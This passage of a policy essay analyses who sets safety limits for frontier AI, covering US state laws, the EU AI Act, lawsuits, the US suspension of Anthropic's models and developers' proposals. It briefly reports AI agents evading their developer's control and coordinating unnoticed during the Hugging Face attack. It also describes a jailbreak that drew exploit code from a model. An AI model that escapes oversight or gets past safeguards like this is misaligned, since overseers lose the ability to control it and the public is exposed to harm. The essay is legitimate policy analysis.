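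Public standards avoid that problem but leave someone else to decide how much safety is enough. On 12 November, Public Citizen and three other advocacy groups asked a court to make the most extreme version of that decision. They sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and the SpaceX companies that develop AI, seeking to stop them from developing or deploying new models, according to *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026).

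The groups rely on the same Unfair Competition Law as the state. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) argues that the companies cannot reliably control their models and have no realistic plan to prevent harm. Much of its evidence comes from the companies. For instance, Anthropic told investors in November that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover the harm from a catastrophic AI incident.

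This suit faces greater obstacles than California's. Private plaintiffs under the Unfair Competition Law must show that they lost money or property, while the Attorney General does not. The groups are also asking for much more. A judge could order OpenAI to isolate its tests properly without deciding how dangerous frontier AI is in general, but would almost certainly have to decide that before stopping five companies from building new models. A company's admission that its work is risky does not show that the work is illegal, since many lawful industries warn investors about disasters.

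### Whether enforcement is erasing the split

The Hugging Face attack straddles the line between present harm and catastrophic risk. It hit a real company, but nobody died and the damage was far below $1 billion. It was alarming because AI agents evaded their developer's control and worked together for days without the developer noticing. An incident like this can become a consumer-protection case even though the worry behind it is a future catastrophe.

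The split has started to narrow in the courts, where state attorneys general are using the same kinds of law against OpenAI for both kinds of danger. The statutes are still as different as before, and the narrowing may not last. One suit over one unusual attack is weak evidence, and OpenAI could still persuade a court that nuisance law doesn't cover laboratory tests.

The timing of official action also suggests that officials still find it easier to act on harm that has already happened. California sued less than four months after OpenAI disclosed the attack. The state had taken no public action on the Midas Project's first complaint, which concerned missing precautions rather than an injury, nearly ten months after it was made. The Attorney General may be investigating privately, or may think that OpenAI's reading of its framework was reasonable. But if officials usually wait for harm, they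 will do little to prevent a danger whose first serious instance could kill many people. The EU's information requests are better suited to preventing such harm, if the AI Office acts on the answers.

So far the record fits neither view of the new laws well. On the ratification view, officials should be checking whether companies published and followed their documents, but California has brought no public case of that kind under SB 53. The temporary-phase view implies that officials will judge whether safeguards are adequate. California is now doing so, but it did not need new legislation on frontier models, because it is using laws that existed long before developers wrote their first safety policies.

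A settlement could still bring the case closer to the ratification view. The state might accept a binding promise to keep the protections OpenAI has announced since the attack, in which case California would be enforcing measures that OpenAI chose. If a judge instead decided how securely a laboratory must isolate dangerous models, regardless of the company's plans, OpenAI would have to meet a standard that California's legislature has never written.

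## Who sets the limits, governments or developers

The laws on frontier models leave most decisions about safeguards to developers. Governments have decided which models and companies the rules cover, while developers decide which abilities count as dangerous and how much risk may remain at release. A judge in California's case against OpenAI may have to decide how securely a laboratory must test dangerous models. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department briefly took the release decision away from Anthropic, but it published no standard that other developers could follow.

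### Three kinds of limit

Scope thresholds are the easiest limits for a government to set, because officials can measure computation and revenue without knowing how dangerous a model is. According to CSET, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations already covered GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Grok 3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet when the Code of Practice appeared. Capability thresholds are harder to set because they require a reliable test of what a model can do. Risk acceptance criteria also require a judgement about how much danger to accept for a model's benefits, which no test can provide.

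| Kind of limit | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU AI Act and Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope threshold | The legislature: 10^26 operations, and $500 million in revenue for the main duties | The legislature: the same figures | EU legislators: more than 10^25 operations for the safety duties |
| Capability threshold | The developer | The developer | The developer, but it must be measurable and cover four compulsory risks |
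| Risk acceptance criterion | The developer | The developer | The developer, but it must fix the criterion before deciding on release |

Developers seldom state the last of these limits clearly. Stelling and colleagues found that developers' frameworks often rely on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. A company that states no tolerance still accepts some level of risk when it decides that its protections are good enough, but outsiders can't see that level or notice when it rises.

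Several companies measure their models' risk against that of their competitors' models, which could let risk rise across the whole industry. Suppose every company promises to add no more than a little risk to that of the models already on the market. Each release then raises the baseline for the next, and after ten releases the total risk could be far above what anyone would have accepted at the start, even though every company kept its promise.

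### A model trained with 3 × 10^26 operations

A hypothetical company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, three times the threshold in California and New York and 30 times the EU's. The company asks people with no scientific training to plan the production of a dangerous virus. Of these people, 10% produce a workable plan without the model, and 30% do with it.

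In California, the next step depends on the company's own framework. If the framework sets its capability threshold at a 40% success rate, the model falls below the threshold and the company can release it without stronger protections. If the threshold is 25%, the company has to add whatever protections its framework promises for that level. Suppose it adds filters that lower the success rate to 12%. Someone must then decide whether a rise from 10% to 12% is acceptable.

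SB 53 leaves that decision to the company, so either threshold would be lawful. The company could even raise its threshold from 25% to 40% shortly before the release, as long as it published the new framework and its reasons within 30 days.

From January 2027, the ownership statement and more detailed framework that New York requires will give the state more information about the company and its methods. Here too, though, the company will decide whether 12% is low enough.

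Under the EU Code, the company chooses its own criterion, but it must do so in advance and can't relax it just before release. If it has set a maximum of 15%, the model passes at 12%. If it has set 11%, it must improve the filters and test again. The company must send the AI Office a report justifying its conclusion, but it does not need the Office's approval before release.

The company therefore makes the first decision under all three sets of rules, but only EU officials receive the full argument for the model's safety and can reject it.

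Scope thresholds can still matter a great deal for a company close to them. With $400 million in revenue, the same company would not have to publish a framework in either state. The EU duties would still apply, because they depend on the computation used to train the model, not on revenue.

### New York's power to make rules

Among state agencies, New York's Department of Financial Services has the most room to change this arrangement. After consulting the public, its new office can issue regulations to carry out the RAISE Act. These may include "additional reporting or publication requirements to facilitate safety and transparency", as the law firm Wiley notes in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

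That wording probably allows the Department to make the company in the example publish its 25% threshold, its 12% result and the method behind both, but probably not to change the threshold to 20%. A developer could argue in court that the power covers information, not safety levels, and point out that legislators deleted the ban on deploying dangerous models from the final law.

Publication could still put pressure on companies over the limits they set. If one company accepts 12% and another accepts 20% on the same test, the second has to explain its higher figure to customers, journalists and legislators. The Department already supervises banks, so it has experience with companies that estimate their own risks. From January 2028 its office must also report to the governor and legislature each year and can recommend changes to the law, so New York could gather the evidence for a public limit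 before it has the power to set one.

The Department can also let developers report incidents under federal rules instead of New York's, but only if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. The law firm Davis Polk notes that no such federal rules exist yet.

### The AI Office's power to restrict a model

Since August, the European Commission has had the power to restrict a model's access to the EU market, wherever the developer is based, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models*. It can also fine a company for refusing to provide information.

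If the AI Office restricted the model in the example because 12% was too high, it would set a risk acceptance criterion, regardless of the company's own framework. Other developers would then have a good idea of what the Office would tolerate, even if it never published a general number. A few such decisions could create a public standard.

The Office would still have to defend its judgement. A company that had followed the Code could argue that it had chosen its criterion in advance, tested the model properly and met the criterion. The Office would then need to show why the criterion itself was too loose, and the law contains no number to compare it with. Its case would be stronger if the company had broken its own rule. Officials may therefore begin with those cases, which would leave the developers' criteria in place.

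### The suspension of Mythos 5 and Fable 5

Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, issued the order that made Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 on 12 June 2026. He wrote to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the company would need a licence before any foreign person could use Fable 5 or the related Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States. Gizmodo reports that the company had less than 90 minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

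Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share an underlying model. Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public three days earlier with strong safeguards, according to the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity.

#### The legal basis

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and its regulations. They allow the Commerce Department to send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a licence requirement immediately and without public consultation. According to Just Security, the Department has used such letters fairly regularly to control sales of computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Lutnick's action was the first known use of US export controls on a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable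 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the two provisions that the letter cited. One concerns military-intelligence uses by users from certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela. The other allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. Yet the order covered foreign nationals from every country, and the letter identified no military-intelligence use that the models made possible.

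It is also unclear whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. The regulations restrict the "release" of technology to foreigners, but a Fable user gets answers without seeing the model's weights or code. In 2016 the Commerce Department said that potential access to a technology was not a release. The Department could argue that a foreign laboratory can copy much of a model's ability by training another model on huge numbers of its answers, known as *distillation*. But under the Department's rules on ordinary software, sharing the machine-readable version of a program with a foreigner in the United States isn't an export, even though engineers can sometimes reconstruct the original code from it.

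The Harvard essay concludes that the order's legal backing was "novel and uncertain". Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, finds the authority plausible, and strongest for the model's weights, but thinks a ban on all foreign access would depend on showing that Anthropic's safeguards were inadequate. One customer challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the government lifted it.

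#### The dispute over the danger

Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic, had found a way past some of Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Rozenshtein reports that David Sacks, formerly the White House's "AI czar", said that the government asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused.

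Anthropic says the technique was narrow and gave users no special capabilities. In its tests, many less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same exploit, including its much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company argued that applying this standard across the industry would essentially halt new releases.

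If Anthropic's tests are right, a capability threshold strict enough to cover Fable would also have covered models that stayed on sale. Six days after the order, four House members from both parties asked the Commerce Department whether it had tested all models against the same standard (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They also asked which criteria would lead the Department to restore access, and who would decide. Developers had no published answer to any of these questions when the order arrived.

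#### How the suspension ended

The government allowed some US organisations to use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the remaining controls on 30 June. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99% of cases. The company says researchers at the Commerce Department's AI testing centre had examined both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is unclear which general standard the old safeguards failed to meet.

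So Anthropic designed the solution, and the episode produced no public limit that another company could apply to its next model. It may still have affected other developers. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that the US government also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to vetted partners. Developers probably take such a request more seriously after a competitor has lost its newest products in an evening.

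Developers have since started to write the missing standard themselves. Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a scale for the severity of *jailbreaks*, which are techniques for getting past a model's safeguards. The draft scores each one on four points:

- how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- how many kinds of attack it helps with;
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack;
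- how easily someone could find it.

On Anthropic's evidence, Amazon's technique would score low on the first point, so officials using this scale might not have suspended Fable. Anthropic hopes the scale will become a basis for rules that bind the whole industry.

### Proposals for binding limits

The two largest independent developers had already proposed more regular procedures. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) contrasts their plans, which appeared eight days apart. OpenAI's plan includes an evaluator who cannot block a release. Anthropic's would let the government block or reverse the release of a model that fails its tests, much as the US aviation regulator can ground aircraft. The Institute notes that OpenAI's plan depends on threshold definitions and assessment bodies that policymakers would still have to create.

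Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* would limit the government's power to models that pose a significant risk of catastrophic harm, and warns against overly broad powers. Amodei, the head of Anthropic, explained the reasoning in an essay the same month. He wrote that safety advocates, including his own company, had concentrated on measures such as transparency laws because nothing else had seemed possible, and that these measures "are not enough". His judgement applies to SB 53, which Anthropic endorsed more prominently than any other company.

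#### Amodei's speed limit

At the end of November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and a way to pace the development of the most advanced models. Under his proposal, the government could block risky training as well as risky releases. The power to block training matters because a model can be dangerous before anyone sells it, as the attack on Hugging Face showed.

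The speed limit would make a company wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, so that people have time to study the model first. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to Michael Parekh's *AI: Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027* (2026). A law with the longer wait would therefore go beyond Anthropic's current practice, requiring a wait four to six times as long.

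The evaluators would help officials check whether a company was keeping to such limits. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes them as outsiders with much the same access as employees. Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman have promised to admit them. US law has long provided for similar on-site inspection of nuclear plants, banks and meat producers.

Early attempts were limited. After the Hugging Face attack, METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI but could not question the model involved. Charnock, Williams and colleagues want continuous assessments, detailed public reports at least every quarter, and a way to report serious problems to a government body if the company fails to fix them. But if an evaluator reports that a model raises the success rate to 12%, someone with the power to act still needs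 a criterion for deciding whether that is too high.

#### Altman and Brockman's limits on ability

On 30 November, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed that laboratories agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The limits would change over time, and a company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each one. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring ability by *perplexity*.

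Perplexity shows how well a model predicts text. If a model gives the words that actually come next probabilities p₁, p₂, …, pₙ, then:

perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(−1/n)

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. If that probability rises to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. A lower number means better prediction, so a limit would bar companies from going below a set figure unless they showed stronger safeguards. Perplexity is attractive for this purpose because it gives one number for any language model, while a test of biology or hacking covers only one danger.

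Jared Kaplan of Anthropic published the company's own figures four days later and offered to collaborate, but raised serious objections. In Anthropic's *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable, that companies could easily game it, and that a limit would push them towards more reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for completing tasks, and can make it much better at a task such as breaking into a computer network without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A company could therefore stay within the limit while its model became more dangerous.

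Any limit that relies on a proxy for danger has this problem. Laws that use computation to decide which models they cover have it too, but a mistake there only puts a model in the wrong legal category. A poor measure of ability would be more harmful, because the company and the public might both treat a dangerous model as safe.

#### How the proposals compare

The table sets these proposals beside the emergency power in the July draft of the FRONTIER Act.

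| Proposal | What triggers the limit | Who could stop a model |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's plan from mid-2026 | Thresholds that policymakers would still have to define | The evaluator could not |
| Anthropic's plan of June 2026 | Failing tests, or a significant risk of catastrophe | The government |
| FRONTIER Act, July draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | The federal government, in an emergency |
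| Amodei's plan of November 2026 | Risky training, or AI helping to build its successor too quickly | The government |
| Altman and Brockman's proposal | Ability beyond an agreed level, possibly measured by perplexity | Laboratories would agree on the limits |

The plans that give the government the most power provide little detail on how much risk would justify using it. Altman and Brockman come closer to proposing a number, but they want the laboratories to agree on the limits.

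None of this is close to becoming law. Parekh notes that Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January. Londono (2026), in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, sees an appetite for strict rules among the new members. But President Trump could veto a bill, and his administration says it prefers light regulation. Londono expects this to favour a modest compromise. If that means more disclosure and no power to block a model, developers would still set the limits, as they do under SB 53.

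### Limits that developers write and governments enact

If Congress enacted Amodei's speed limit, it could support either view of the new laws. A developer would have proposed the rule and tested a weaker version, which fits the ratification view, but the government would have set a binding limit beyond existing practice, which fits the temporary-phase view.

The more useful question is who controls the limit after it becomes law. Suppose Congress sets the wait at 60 days, lets an agency lengthen it, and gives that agency its own evaluators to decide which models are "much stronger". The developers would then have lost control of the limit, even though one of them wrote the first draft. If each company instead decided whether its new model was strong enough to trigger the wait, the ratification view would fit better, because a company could avoid the wait by describing its model as a small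 improvement.

To control a limit in practice, an agency would need staff, access to models and a quick procedure for revising the limit, as well as the legal authority to change it. OSHA's outdated chemical limits show that legal authority alone is not enough.

The jailbreak scale is a harder case, since developers would write both the measure and the response to each score. If a government adopted it unchanged, officials could enforce it but would rely on the companies' view of what counts as serious. This would support the ratification view even with heavy penalties. Public testers could change that by scoring jailbreaks themselves and revising the scale when their results disagreed with the companies'.

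### The charge of regulatory capture

Critics see self-interest in proposals like these. *AI leaders beg* (Axios, 2026) reports that Sacks called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", which is when a regulator comes to serve the companies it oversees. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) says the plan was poorly received outside Anthropic.

The charge is plausible, because compliance costs burden small companies most. A compulsory wait that slows everyone could also protect the companies already ahead. And a company that writes the first draft can choose a measure on which its own models do well.

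Amodei replies that a company can show that responsible practices are possible and put pressure on others to match them, and that Anthropic has repeatedly given up revenue or part of its lead to do so. Neither point shows that a particular rule is fair. The design of his speed limit is a better defence, because it would first bind the companies whose models are strong enough to help build their successors. Anthropic is one of them, and a 60-day wait would hurt it far more than a start-up with weaker models. In his June essay, which Rozenshtein quotes, Amodei also asked for protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Such protection would limit the government's ability to favour Anthropic as well as to punish it.

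Sacks's alternative also has problems. He defended the June suspension, in which officials restricted one company's models without a published standard. Officials can favour one developer over another at least as easily without a law setting such a standard as with one, and outsiders are less likely to notice.

Congress could reduce the risk of regulatory capture while still consulting the people who know the models best. It could exempt small developers whose models fall below a capability threshold, have a public body choose the tests, and require that body to publish its reasons for adopting or rejecting any limit a company proposes. Anthropic and OpenAI could still suggest limits, but the public body could reject them.
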